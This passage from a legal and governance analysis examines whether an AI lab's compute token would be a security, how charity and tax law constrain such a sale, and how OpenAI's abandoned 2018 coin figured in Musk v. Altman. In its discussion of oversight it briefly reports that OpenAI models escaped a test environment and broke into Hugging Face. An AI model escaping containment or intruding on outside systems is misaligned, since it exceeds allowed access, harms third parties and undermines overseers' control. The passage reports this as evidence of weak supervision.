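All four elements must be present, though some courts merge the last two. The efforts must be managerial and essential to the venture's success, so routine administration doesn't count. The item sold needn't resemble a financial product. Courts have found investment contracts in sales of beavers, chinchillas and Scotch whisky, according to *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026), an interpretation that the SEC issued jointly with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates commodity derivatives.

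Things people buy to use generally fall outside securities law. In United Housing Foundation v. Forman (1975), residents of a New York housing cooperative had to buy "stock" to get an apartment. The Supreme Court held that the stock was not a security because the residents wanted somewhere to live. It noted that the cooperative's sales bulletin repeatedly stressed the project's nonprofit nature and never used the prospect of profit to attract buyers. A nonprofit lab selling computing would want a court to treat its sales like those in Forman rather than the citrus grove investments in SEC v. W.J. Howey Co. (1946).

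### Four tokens that failed the test

The SEC first applied the test to tokens in a July 2017 report on The DAO, an investment fund that ran on the Ethereum blockchain. In 2016 The DAO had sold about 1.15 billion tokens for ether worth roughly $150 million. Holders were supposed to vote on which projects to support and share the returns, but a hacker diverted about a third of the ether before The DAO had funded any projects.

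In its 2017 report on The DAO, the SEC concluded that ether counted as money and that token buyers reasonably expected profits from other people's work. Holders' votes did not change this, because curators chosen by the founders decided which proposals could go to a vote, and the holders were too scattered and anonymous to act together. The SEC brought no charges and published the report as a warning. Under this reasoning, giving the public a vote is unlikely to take a lab's token out of securities law.

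Munchee, a California company with an app for reviewing restaurant meals, offered a token closer to prepaid compute. It hoped to raise $15 million, and people would eventually use the token to buy meals and advertising. The SEC contacted Munchee the day after sales opened in the fall of 2017. Munchee stopped the sale within hours and returned about $60,000 to some 40 buyers, so the SEC imposed no penalty in its order of December 11.

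Munchee called its product a utility token and told buyers it had checked the Howey test and saw no significant risk. But it also promised to get the token listed, described how its own work would raise the token's value, and linked to a video that advertised gains of 199%. The SEC found that the token would have been a security even if buyers could already have used it. On the same day, the SEC's chairman, Jay Clayton, warned that calling a token a utility did not stop it from being a security. OpenAI's founders were discussing their coin about five weeks later, so their lawyers could have read both documents.

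Kik, a Canadian messaging company, raised nearly $100 million in 2017 by selling a token called Kin, with more than half of the money coming from Americans. About half the money came from around 50 wealthy or professional buyers, who signed contracts for future tokens at a discount, and the rest came from the public. The SEC sued Kik in 2019. Kik argued that people would spend Kin inside its app, and that under its terms it owed buyers nothing beyond the tokens.

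In September 2020 a federal judge in New York ruled for the SEC against Kik without a trial. Kik had pooled the money and used it to build the system that the token's value depended on. Its chief executive had told audiences that buyers could profit as demand rose for a limited supply, and at launch buyers could do little with Kin except get digital stickers. The judge also treated the private and public sales as a single offering, so the private sale did not qualify for the exemption for sales to wealthy investors. Kik agreed to pay a $5 million penalty, about 5% of what it had raised, and did not have to refund buyers.

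Telegram tried to avoid this outcome by selling only to professionals. In early 2018 its buyers signed contracts to receive Grams once the company's blockchain was running. Telegram accepted that the contracts were securities and relied on an exemption for private sales. But it argued that the Grams would be a currency by the time buyers received them, so buyers could freely resell them. Many crypto lawyers recommended this two-stage design at the time, and OpenAI would probably have considered it.

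The judge, P. Kevin Castel, considered the plan as a whole instead of each stage. Buyers in the first round had paid about 38 cents a Gram and those in the second $1.33, both well below the price at which Telegram expected trading to begin. The discount gave them a strong reason to resell to the public, and the second group could do so on the first day of trading. Castel therefore saw the professional buyers as middlemen in an unregistered sale to the public, made without disclosure. In March 2020 he barred Telegram from delivering the Grams while the case continued. In a settlement that June, Telegram agreed to pay an $18.5 million penalty on top of the $1.2 billion refund.

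Castel found only that the SEC was likely to win, and the case settled before any court gave a final ruling. But his reasoning would apply easily to a lab that sold discounted compute tokens to crypto funds. The funds would have no use for the computing and would buy the tokens to resell them, and the price would depend on whether the lab built its data center.

### What the SEC's staff allowed

A lab could have sold a compute token legally in 2019 if it did not need the proceeds to build its platform. In April of that year, the SEC's staff gave a no-action letter, a statement that they would not recommend enforcement if the facts were as described, to TurnKey Jet, a charter airline. Its customers could buy tokens for $1 each and redeem them for flights at the same value. The company agreed that the tokens would work from the day of sale, that customers could not move them outside its own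 system, and that it would not advertise them as an investment or use the proceeds to build the platform.

The last condition defeats the purpose of a token sale for a lab that wants money to build a data center. TurnKey Jet's tokens were in effect prepaid vouchers.

SEC staff took a more lenient position in 2025, when they issued a no-action letter to a foundation that pays tokens to people who supply a network with hardware. Latham & Watkins' *SEC Staff Issues No-Action Letter for DePIN Token Distributions* (2025) explains the foundation's argument that recipients earn the tokens by their own work, so the "efforts of others" element is missing. The letter could help a lab that wanted to train models on volunteers' machines, as Covenant AI did through Bittensor, but not one that sells tokens for cash. The staff also warned that different facts might lead to a different answer.

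In January 2026 the staff also declined to act against MegPrime, whose customers earn rewards by spending its tokens on everyday purchases, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Digital Asset Developments*. Buyers of MegPrime and TurnKey Jet tokens profit, if at all, by spending them.

### The 2026 interpretation and the proposed exemptions

In March 2026 the SEC and CFTC published their view of how securities law applies to tokens. They list Shiba Inu and the Tezos coin as "digital commodities", which are not securities in themselves. Tezos buyers had claimed that the coin was a security in lawsuits settled six years earlier. Another category, "digital tools", covers tokens that work like tickets or memberships. A token for an hour of computing resembles a ticket, although many digital tools can't be transferred.

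A token that is not itself a security can still be part of an investment contract, as the citrus groves were. Under the interpretation, this happens when the issuer persuades people to buy by promising essential managerial work from which they could reasonably expect to profit. Only promises that the issuer made or authorized before or during the sale count. A fan's online prediction that the token's price will triple doesn't create an investment contract, but Munchee's link to the video might have.

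Once the issuer has kept its promises and said so publicly, the token separates from the investment contract and people can trade it freely. The token also separates if the issuer openly abandons the project, though buyers and the SEC can still pursue the issuer for fraud or for failing to register the original sale.

The SEC and CFTC say that a detailed plan with milestones, staff, funding and an explanation of how holders will profit probably creates an investment contract, while a vague promise with no workable plan probably doesn't. A careful lab is therefore more likely to need registration or an exemption than a careless one, which gives labs a reason to be vague. A lab can reduce the risk of creating an investment contract by describing its data center in detail and saying nothing about the token's price, but it would still have to decide whether to mention that holders can resell.

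A lab should also be careful about promising too much research. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Crypto Coordination Takes Shape* (2026) warns that tokens may have an uncertain path out of securities law when the issuer defines its development work as open-ended. A lab can finish delivering 20,000 working GPUs, but if it promises to build AGI that benefits humanity and suggests that the token's value depends on this, it may never be able to announce that the work is complete.

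In August 2026 the SEC proposed *Regulation Crypto Assets*, which would create new exemptions for selling such tokens. An issuer could raise up to $5 million over four years after filing a public notice and some written disclosures. It could raise up to $20 million in any 12 months if it also published financial statements, or up to $75 million if an auditor checked them. A separate safe harbor would let an issuer certify that it had finished its promised work, after which the SEC would no longer treat the token as part of an investment contract. State registration rules would not apply to these sales.

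Steptoe's *SEC Proposes Regulation Crypto Assets* notes that an issuer and its affiliates could use the proposed $5 million exemption only once for the same or a very similar token, so a charity and its subsidiary couldn't each use it for that token. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, the proposed exemptions would cover only arrangements in which the token is the sole asset involved, so a lab that sold tokens bundled with shares would need another exemption.

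The comment period on the SEC's proposal closed on October 20, 2026, and the proposal has no effect unless the SEC adopts a final rule, as the compliance firm ACA notes. The German article *Krypto-Gesetz CLARITY Act gescheitert* cites a former CFTC chief of staff who thought the agencies' rules might take more than six months.

The SEC's "innovation exemption" of September 2026, already in force, covers only blockchain versions of shares in public companies, so a private lab can't use it to raise money. A trading venue must notify a company before it puts the company's stock on a blockchain, and the company then has 30 days to refuse. The Block's *SEC Chair Atkins signals broader tokenized securities rulemaking in coming months* (2026) reports that dozens of companies, including Netflix and Home Depot, have refused. If a lab's for-profit arm listed its shares and missed the deadline, a token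 based on them could trade without its consent.

### Congress and the European Union

Congress has tried to write permanent rules in the CLARITY Act, which would divide responsibility for crypto between the SEC and the CFTC. MeriTalk's *Barr Looks to SEC, CFTC to Advance Crypto Regulation* (2026) reports that the House passed it by 294 votes to 134 in July 2025. On September 15, 2026, the Senate voted 49 to 50 on moving it forward, short of the 60 votes needed. Most opponents were Democrats, joined by a few Republicans, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026).

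Supporters will generally have to reintroduce the bill in the Congress that begins in January 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Blockchain And Digital Assets News And Trends* (2026). MeriTalk expects Elizabeth Warren, who has criticized crypto for years, to chair the Senate Banking Committee by then. For now, issuers depend on agency rules that a later administration could withdraw, and SEC chairman Paul Atkins has said legislation is indispensable for lasting rules. A lab selling a token to be redeemed over four or five years would have to consider what the next administration might do.

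The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has governed ordinary token sales since December 30, 2024. It defines a "utility token" as one intended only to give access to a good or service that its issuer supplies, and a prepaid compute token fits that definition well. Before selling one to the European public, the lab would have to write a white paper with prescribed contents and warnings, send it to a national regulator at least 20 working days before publishing it, and take legal responsibility for anything misleading in it. The regulator doesn't approve the paper in advance.

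If the computing isn't available yet, the sale must end within 12 months of the white paper's publication. Ordinary buyers who purchase directly from the lab have 14 days to change their minds, unless the token was already trading. Very small offers and offers only to professional investors don't need a white paper, unless the issuer wants the token listed.

MiCA has no ceiling on how much an issuer can raise, so a lab could in principle sell far more than $75 million of compute tokens in Europe. But MiCA doesn't cover tokens that count as financial instruments, so if the tokens also gave buyers a share of profits, ordinary European securities law would probably apply instead.

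### One token under the rules of 2018 and 2026

In the earlier example, a lab sells 100 million tokens for $2 each, and each token is good for one GPU-hour. The lab will use the $200 million to build the data center, and buyers can resell their tokens in the meantime.

| Howey element | Early 2018 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment of money | Yes, even if buyers pay in crypto | Yes |
| Common enterprise | Very likely, because the lab pools the money to build one data center | The same |
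| Expectation of profit | Likely if anyone connected with the sale talks about listings or rising prices | Depends mainly on what the lab itself promised before the sale |
| Efforts of others | Yes, because the token buys nothing until the lab builds the data center | Yes, until the lab finishes the work and announces it |

The token would very likely have been a security in 2018. In 2026 it might not be, if the lab sold it only as a way to buy computing, but a lab that advertised resale would still risk having it treated as one. The biggest change is in how clear it is when a token stops being part of an investment contract. A lawyer in 2018 could not have said with confidence when that happened, but in 2026 the lab could finish the data center, announce it and expect the SEC to leave later trading alone.

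The permitted amounts have changed much less. In 2018 an existing exemption, Regulation A, let companies raise up to $50 million a year from the public after the SEC reviewed their documents. The SEC raised the limit to $75 million in 2021, so its token proposal would let companies raise the same amount with simpler paperwork. The lab in the example would need three rounds, the last two years after the first. At $75 million a year, OpenAI's $10 billion would have taken 133 years to raise. SingularityNET's $36 million would fit into one year, and Gensyn's $12 million would fit under the lower limit of $20 million.

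Smaller labs would benefit most from the proposed rules. A lab that wanted to raise billions would have to register with the SEC, sell mostly abroad, or sell privately and restrict resale for long enough to avoid Telegram's mistake. Companies also register with the SEC to list their shares, and a lab that could manage registration would probably raise more by selling shares than tokens.

### If the charity issues the token

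A nonprofit might avoid registration. The Securities Act of 1933 exempts securities issued by organizations that operate exclusively for charitable, educational or similar purposes, as long as none of their net earnings goes to private individuals. Churches use this exemption to sell bonds to their members. The exemption has no dollar limit, but the rules against fraud still apply and some states have their own requirements.

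Supporters of token sales rarely mention this exemption, but a nonprofit lab could use it to argue that it may sell its own compute token to the public even if the token is a security. However, a token that paid holders a share of revenue would fail the condition on net earnings, and a large allocation for founders could also put the exemption at risk. In 1963 a federal court in Arizona refused the exemption to a nonprofit hospital because one of its substantial purposes was to make money for its promoters. No court seems to have decided whether the exemption covers a token.

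A for-profit subsidiary can't use this exemption, even if a charity owns every share. OpenAI says its 2018 offering would have involved a subsidiary, which suggests that it was not relying on the exemption. A lab has good tax reasons to use a subsidiary, but doing so means giving up a generous exemption.

### Private benefit and tokens for insiders

Federal tax law imposes two limits on who can gain from a US charity. None of its net earnings may go to insiders such as founders and directors. The charity also can't give more than incidental private benefit to anyone else. In 1989 the US Tax Court refused charitable status to a school for campaign workers because nearly all its graduates went to work for Republicans, even though no insider had profited.

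The rule on outsiders could matter when a charity underprices its token. If the charity sold tokens to a few crypto funds and the tokens then opened on exchanges far above the sale price, as early tokens did on average, the IRS could reasonably ask why the charity had not held an auction. A public auction like Gensyn's would be easier to defend.

Insiders can also owe tax. If a public charity gives someone with substantial influence over it more than fair value, that person owes 25% of the excess, and another 200% if they don't return it in time. Managers who knowingly approved the payment can owe 10% of the excess, up to $20,000 per transaction.

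Suppose a founder's work is worth $1 million a year and the charity gives her a salary of $500,000 plus tokens worth $2.5 million. She has been overpaid by $2 million, so she owes $500,000 in tax and has to return the $2 million. If she doesn't return it, she owes another $4 million in tax.

A board can put the burden of proof on the IRS if directors with no conflict of interest approve the pay package in advance, base it on what similar organizations pay for similar work, and write down their reasons at the time. Most charities use salary surveys for the comparison. Tokens make it harder, because a token that has never traded has no reliable value on the day the board approves the grant, and the comparable jobs are mostly at companies that pay in shares. The board could use a recent private sale price, but that would be weak evidence if the buyers were the founder's friends. The board can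 avoid the problem by paying staff in dollars.

### Tax on selling computing

A charity pays no income tax on donations or on profits from business substantially related to its mission, but it pays the ordinary 21% corporate rate on profits from unrelated business that it carries on regularly. Selling GPU-hours to a hedge fund would almost certainly count as unrelated. A lab would have a better case that the business was related if it sold the hours to universities for AI safety research, at a low price and under conditions that served its mission. But if it sold them as transferable tokens, it couldn't be sure who would use the hours.

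The lab in the example receives $200 million now but provides the computing to holders over several years, so it could owe tax before it incurs most of the costs it can deduct. If the IRS treats the money as advance payment for services, the lab can generally put off reporting it for only one year. If it had few costs to deduct by then, its tax bill could approach $42 million, or 21% of what it raised. It might pay less tax in later years or recover some of the tax, but it would need the cash for the first bill immediately.

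A charity that earns too much from unrelated business can also lose its tax exemption. The usual solution is a taxable subsidiary that runs the business, pays its own tax and sends the charity any profit as dividends. This would protect the charity's status but would not solve the timing problem.

### Assets that belong to a purpose

A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, a duty lawyers describe as a charitable trust. In California this duty can cover everything a charitable corporation owns, including money it has earned. In Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger (1977), a nonprofit set up to run a hospital leased the building to a company and planned to spend the rent on clinics for the poor. The court held that it could not, even though the clinics were a good cause, because its purpose was to run a hospital.

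A lab would have to check its founding documents and the terms of its gifts before promising computing capacity. If a donor had paid for 1,000 GPUs to be used for safety research, the lab couldn't sell time on them to token holders. Even without such a gift, a board that committed more than half the lab's machines to outside customers would need to explain how this served the mission. The board could answer that the token sale paid for machines the lab would otherwise not have, which is a good argument if the lab kept a reasonable share of the capacity for research.

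Selling the token also creates creditors. People who hold a claim to 100 million GPU-hours would probably have to be paid or given their computing time before a failing charity could pass its remaining assets to another nonprofit. Donors might not realize that their gifts could be used to meet obligations to traders. A separate subsidiary would help here too, provided the charity didn't guarantee the tokens.

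An attorney general can sue if the board gets this wrong, and charities must notify the attorney general before some transactions. A California charity generally has to give 20 days' written notice before it disposes of all or substantially all of its assets. A token sale alone might not reach that threshold, but moving the lab's researchers, models and computers into the company that issues the token probably would.

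### What California and Delaware asked of OpenAI

OpenAI's 2025 restructuring is the best guide to what regulators might demand if a lab wanted to raise money against a charity's assets. OpenAI wanted to replace its capped-return structure with ordinary shares, which would be easier to sell. The nonprofit gave up its claim to profits above the caps and received a large stake in the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers at two advocacy groups that criticized the restructuring, values that stake at close to $200 billion. It counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained in return for not opposing the deal.

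The table applies some of these conditions to a token that OpenAI's company might issue. The last column gives the critics' assessment in September 2026.

| Condition | Effect on a token sale | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors | Token holders could not elect any | Compliant |
| The nonprofit must approve in writing any new stock that can elect directors, and any sale of material assets | A token with those powers would probably need its consent | Presumed compliant |
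| Company directors consider only the mission on safety and security | They could not release a model early to support the token's price | Potentially noncompliant |
| The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release | Holders would have to accept the loss if the price fell | Compliant |
| The company gives the nonprofit staff and resources free of charge | The company could not promise all its capacity to token holders | Potentially noncompliant |
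| The company reports publicly each year on its progress towards the mission | Holders and regulators could compare the sale with its stated purpose | First report not yet due |

A token without votes would probably avoid most of these controls. Issuing one wouldn't elect directors, change the mission or sell the company's main assets, so OpenAI's for-profit company could arguably do it without the nonprofit's written approval. The nonprofit must also give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain changes, such as a change of control, but a plain compute token wouldn't trigger that requirement either. Regulators would have to rely on their regular meetings with OpenAI to learn about the token. If another lab proposed a token as part of a restructuring, regulators would be wise to add token sales to the changes that require notice.

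The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that the committee had formally requested model delays twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data. If a token were listed, committee members would know of each delay before traders did, so any trading blackout would have to cover them too.

The critics' main complaint is that conditions are hard to enforce without information. An agreement can give a charity the right to stop its subsidiary, but that right is of little use if nobody at the charity knows about the problem. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On June 27, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it was not required. Not For Private Gain could not find out whether the safety committee had known about the earlier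 problems, and found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help it supervise the company.

Director independence has been another weak point. By September OpenAI had not named the second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, a step required by late October. It had added David Vélez and Robin Vince, who sit on both boards and run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Such directors would have an even more direct conflict if OpenAI sold computing in advance through tokens, because their own companies might hold the tokens. The critics are not neutral, but the facts they give about the two boards are easy to check. They acknowledge that OpenAI meets the requirement for a majority of independent directors under a narrow definition.

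### Questions no court has decided

No court seems to have ruled on a token sold purely for use and redeemable for AI computing. Kik and Telegram lost partly because buyers had little or nothing to use at the time. A lab that already ran a popular service and sold transferable credits for it would have a stronger case than either, but some buyers would still be speculators. Courts have not settled how many buyers must be speculating before a useful product counts as an investment.

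Judges also disagree about resale. In 2023 Judge Analisa Torres held that Ripple, a payments company, had sold securities when it sold its XRP tokens directly to institutions, but not when it sold them on exchanges, where buyers couldn't know whose tokens they were getting. Weeks later, in a case against another crypto company, Terraform Labs, Judge Jed Rakoff of the same New York court declined to make that distinction. Ripple and the SEC dropped their appeals in 2025, so no higher court resolved the disagreement. Mondaq's *SEC Clarifies the Application of Federal Securities Laws to Crypto Assets* lists the "traveling investment contract", the idea that an issuer's promises follow a token from one holder to the next, among the questions that the March 2026 interpretation leaves open.

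Courts don't have to accept that interpretation either. The SEC and CFTC acknowledge that it doesn't replace the Howey test, and in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Buyers can generally sue for their money back within a year of an unregistered sale, even if the SEC considers the sale legal. A lab that relied on a lenient SEC in 2026 could therefore still lose a lawsuit brought by its token buyers, especially if the token's price had fallen.

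No court appears to have decided whether selling a token backed by a charity's computers breaches a charitable trust, or whether token holders or the charity's purpose would take priority if there weren't enough computers for both. Musk's charitable trust claim against OpenAI didn't raise either question, because OpenAI never sold its coin. The 2025 conditions won't lead to a ruling on either question soon, because California and Delaware obtained them by agreement and it is mainly up to their attorneys general whether to ask a judge to enforce them.

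## How the objections were weighed in Musk v. Altman

The coin offering is a small part of Musk v. Altman. When Musk's lawyers amended their complaint in November 2024, they gave it one paragraph and part of the next in a 107-page document. Both sides still returned to it over the following year and a half because the same few emails could help either of them. Musk had objected to this way of raising money in January 2018, and the lawyers used his objection to argue about who had lied and what he had known.

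### What each side said about the coin

In the *First Amended Complaint* (2024), Musk's lawyers called the plan a "scam-worthy" ICO and a "get-rich-quick scheme" that Musk had stopped. In September 2017 Altman had told Musk he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit, and Brockman had sent a similar assurance. The lawyers presented the coin, proposed four months later, as proof that these assurances were lies. In the heading above this argument, they accused the defendants of doing "secretly" what they had failed to do openly. The accusation of secrecy fits badly with the exhibit they cited, an email about the coin from Altman to Musk.

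The lawyers were also selective about Tesla. The morning after he refused the coin, Musk endorsed the plan to use Tesla as OpenAI's "cash cow". The lawyers wrote that he "briefly toyed" with the idea and placed this before the quarrel of September 2017, so a reader of the complaint would think he had dropped it months before he refused the coin. Yet they cited the same exhibit for both the Tesla idea and the refusal.

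In a January 2026 post, OpenAI replied that Musk had initially agreed to the offering and to the for-profit subsidiary it involved, but it did not defend the coin on its merits. Altman and Brockman hadn't defended it to Musk in 2018 either, and Brockman had told him that the founders' thinking was moving in the same direction as his.

Musk testified about OpenAI's coin on April 29, 2026. When a lawyer asked about the offering and he had to explain cryptocurrency to the jury, he said that some coins have merit "but most of them are scams". *Elon Musk likes Bitcoin* (Kubinec, 2026) takes the quotation from a New York Times reporter in the courtroom. Musk was talking about crypto in general, so the remark is poor evidence of what he thought of OpenAI's coin eight years earlier, in 2018.

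Musk's record with crypto is mixed. Tesla bought $1.5 billion of bitcoin in 2021 and sold three-quarters of it the next year, but still held 11,509 bitcoin in early 2026. This doesn't contradict his testimony, since buying an established coin is different from issuing a new one. His tweets about Dogecoin, a joke token, are harder to reconcile with his testimony. They helped push up its price around 2021, so he wasn't always worried about what an association with a token might do to someone's credibility.

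### The claims and the verdict

By late April 2026 the fraud claims were out of the case and two claims remained for trial, according to Fortune (2026). One was breach of charitable trust. Musk said he had donated on the conditions that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and open-source its technology, and that the defendants had broken both. The other was unjust enrichment, the claim that someone has kept a benefit at another person's expense and should in fairness return it. Musk also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach of trust.

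As well as seeking money, Musk wanted the court to undo OpenAI's reorganization and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had let the case go to trial in January 2026. OpenAI had argued that Musk couldn't sue because his donations had reached it through other organizations, including donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose sponsor legally owns the money. In *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw), she reasoned that a donor who attaches a purpose to a gift can sue to enforce it, even if the gift passes through an intermediary. She left it to the trial to settle whether Musk had attached such conditions. After this ruling, a large donor who loses an argument over a nonprofit's funding may sue.

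Time limits decided the trial. Musk filed the suit in August 2024. He had two years to sue for unjust enrichment, according to the judge's order, and three for breach of charitable trust, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). OpenAI therefore needed to show, roughly, that he knew or should have known of the alleged wrongs before August 2022 for the unjust enrichment claim and before August 2021 for the charitable trust claim. When OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to end the case without a trial, it raised time limits against the fraud and unjust enrichment claims but not against the charitable trust claim. By the verdict, the defense covered both remaining claims.

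After three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours on May 18, 2026 to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late (Michigan Public (2026)). They decided quickly because of the verdict form, which Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* describes. The first question was whether Musk had brought the charitable trust claim too late, and the jurors answered yes, as they did for unjust enrichment. Under the form's instructions they then stopped, so they never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission or whether Microsoft had helped.

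They also never reached OpenAI's "unclean hands" defense, which relies on the rule that a court may refuse to help a plaintiff who has behaved badly in the same matter. OpenAI said Musk had hired away its staff to build a rival, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Deciding that defense would have brought the jury closest to judging Musk's motives.

The jury was advisory because both claims were for a judge to decide. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict as the court's own the same day. She told the courtroom that there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding and that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". She adopted the verdict in a written order on May 20.

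Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern, told Bloomberg Law (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026) that an advisory jury's verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. The appeals judges would review Gonzalez Rogers's decision, and they normally accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless those findings are clearly wrong.

Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and vowed to appeal. He normally can't appeal until the whole case ends, and his antitrust claims are still pending. On May 19 he asked for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. As of August 10, according to Mondaq, the judge had not granted one and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal.

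The rest of the case concerns other subjects. In June Gonzalez Rogers expressed doubt about the antitrust claims, given the "fierce competition" in AI. On July 1 she appointed R. David Proctor, a retired federal judge, as mediator. If mediation fails, he will help her manage the antitrust claims. OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk are also pending. Musk and his AI company, xAI, denied them on August 10.

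The jury and the judge decided only that Musk sued too late, so the verdict is not a judgment for or against the coin offering. An appeal would also concern whether he sued in time, the remaining claims concern competition and Musk's conduct towards OpenAI, and a settlement would not produce a ruling on the events of 2018.

### Four inferences from one episode

The two sides drew four different conclusions from the coin plan. A fair test of each is whether the same emails would exist if it were false.

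Musk's refusal to support the ICO tells us little about his motives. His lawyers offer it as evidence that he cared about OpenAI's mission. He did turn down a plan that might have raised a lot of money, and he did so to protect OpenAI's credibility. But he also warned about the credibility of "everyone associated with the ICO", which included himself. Someone who cared only about his own reputation, or who wanted Tesla to win the argument, could have written the same four sentences.

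Musk's later payments are better evidence of his commitment. He had threatened to cut his involvement to almost nothing, yet after he resigned he paid just under $10 million over about three years for OpenAI's offices. The lease, which the complaint says he held through one of his companies, may have partly obliged him to pay, but the size of the sum suggests he still cared about the organization.

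OpenAI uses the episode to argue that Musk accepted a for-profit arm. This requires that he agreed to the coin in mid-January, which only OpenAI asserts, and understood that a subsidiary would issue it. Concluding that he accepted the company OpenAI became, and not just a subsidiary that raises money, is a bigger step. According to the judge's order, OpenAI later moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the intellectual property it had at the time out of the nonprofit. She found no evidence that Altman had told Musk about this. Musk's lawyers had anticipated OpenAI's argument, conceding in the complaint that a charity can raise money through a for-profit company without much cause for worry, and said that the issue was one of degree.

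OpenAI has stronger evidence than the coin that Musk was willing to have a for-profit entity, at least one he expected to control. Its notes of a September 2017 call show him wanting to move from a nonprofit to a "B-corp or C-corp or something", while keeping the nonprofit "in some form". He also had a public benefit corporation registered that month. Unlike the coin evidence, these records don't depend on an undocumented conversation in January.

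The coin is limited evidence for either side on timing. Musk certainly knew about it in January 2018, more than three years before the earlier of the two cut-off dates. But the founders dropped the plan, and Brockman wrote in the email accepting Musk's refusal that they would try their best to remain a nonprofit. A donor who read that could reasonably have felt reassured.

Musk's lawyers weakened their own position by arguing that the coin proved the September 2017 promises false. Musk had known about the coin since January 2018, so if it did prove that, he had the evidence more than six years before he sued.

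Later documents helped OpenAI more. By September 2020 Musk had received the partnership's term sheet and draft announcement, and had publicly complained that Microsoft had captured OpenAI. He said in court that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he did not learn the full extent until 2023. In January the judge thought that a jury could reasonably believe either account. The jurors gave no reasons, so it is unknown whether the coin influenced them.

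Each side also uses the episode as evidence of the other's motive. Musk's lawyers describe the coin as a way for the founders to get rich. No published document gives the founders a share of the tokens, so this is a guess, but it has some basis. Brockman's private notes show that at least one of the people who proposed the coin was thinking about money. In September 2017, while the founders were negotiating over the for-profit company, he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Days after the meeting of November 6, he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions". He was thinking about shares, though, and the notes don't show what he hoped to gain from a coin.

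OpenAI argues that Musk wanted control. According to its post, he said in 2017 that he deserved a majority of the equity, wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars, and surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI. In October, after the talks had failed, he asked for two more board seats, a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some time, and a non-solicitation agreement. OpenAI also says that early in 2017 he had its researchers work on Tesla's Autopilot and then hired Karpathy away. All of this is one party's account of its opponent, though Musk's own email about "initial control" supports the claim that he wanted control.

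### Why a conflicted objector may still be right

Musk had an interest in the coin's failure. He ran Tesla and was its largest shareholder, and the coin was the other founders' best chance of raising billions without him. In the email rejecting the coin, he also promoted a major expansion of AI work at Tesla, and by the next morning he was calling Tesla the only path with any hope of rivaling Google.

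Musk more likely judged the coin harshly and Tesla generously without noticing than argued insincerely. He proposed the Tesla plan openly, and he probably believed that Tesla could pay for the work. According to Brockman's notes from November, he boasted that he could raise $1 billion for Tesla in a week.

A conflict of interest makes an objection less informative, but the objection may still be right. As an invented example, suppose a board thinks a token has a 50% chance of badly damaging the lab. One objector wants his own rival plan to win, so he would object 90% of the time if the token were harmful and 80% if it were harmless. After he objects, the board should put the chance of damage at about 53%. A safety team with no stake might object 80% of the time if the token were harmful and 20% if it were harmless. If the team objects, the board's estimate should rise to 80%.

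The board should still move a little towards a conflicted objector's view, since he is slightly more likely to object when the token is harmful. If he gives a reason that others can check, his motive hardly matters. Musk's claim about credibility was partly checkable, because anyone could have counted the fraudulent coin offerings of 2017 or asked researchers what they thought of them. Hornuf and colleagues published their count of frauds later, but the press had already reported many of the cases.

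The objections also had some support from people who did not share Musk's interest. The safety team's concerns predated Musk's refusal, and Altman, who passed them on, had more reason to play them down than to exaggerate them because he still seemed to want the offering.

Musk's bias shows most clearly in what he left out. He asked what a coin would do to OpenAI's credibility, but he doesn't seem to have asked what joining Tesla would do to it. A charity that had promised to work for everyone would have become the research arm of a carmaker, and OpenAI's founders had already refused to give Musk control of a company set up to pursue the mission. Karpathy, who suggested the "cash cow" plan, also worked for Tesla. A board that heard only Musk's objection would have been fairly warned about the coin but not about the risks of joining Tesla.

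Musk supplied most of OpenAI's cash and threatened to withdraw in the same email, so his refusal would probably have had much the same effect if he had given no reasons. A board can reasonably drop a plan to avoid losing its largest donor, but that reason is separate from whether the plan is bad, and it no longer applies if the donor leaves anyway, as Musk did within three weeks.

### A procedure for boards

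Most of the arguments over the coin would have been shorter if OpenAI's board had formally settled the matter in January 2018. The following procedure is based on where the founders' informal approach went wrong.

The board should first get a written statement of interests from everyone who will argue for or against the plan. Musk would have listed Tesla and his wish for control. Brockman and the other founders would have listed any share they hoped to hold in a subsidiary. Advisers should submit statements too. Zilis carried messages between Musk and the others, and the judge describes her as both an OpenAI board member and a Musk employee. The founders knew all this informally, but written statements would also have informed directors who weren't in the conversations.

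Leaders should hear from staff before committing to a plan, and someone other than the plan's sponsor should collect the answers. Altman deserves credit for planning to consult everyone, but he was promoting the offering, and his one sentence to Musk is the only surviving record of the safety team's objections. An independent director could have collected written comments, with names removed, and asked staff what would change their minds. "Unintended effects" was too vague to test, but the board could have checked a specific fear, such as that a token would create pressure to release models early, against the token's terms.

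Next, the board should compare every serious option on the same criteria. The table does this for OpenAI in January 2018, using what the founders knew or believed at the time.

| Option | Money in prospect | Who would gain power | Threat to credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
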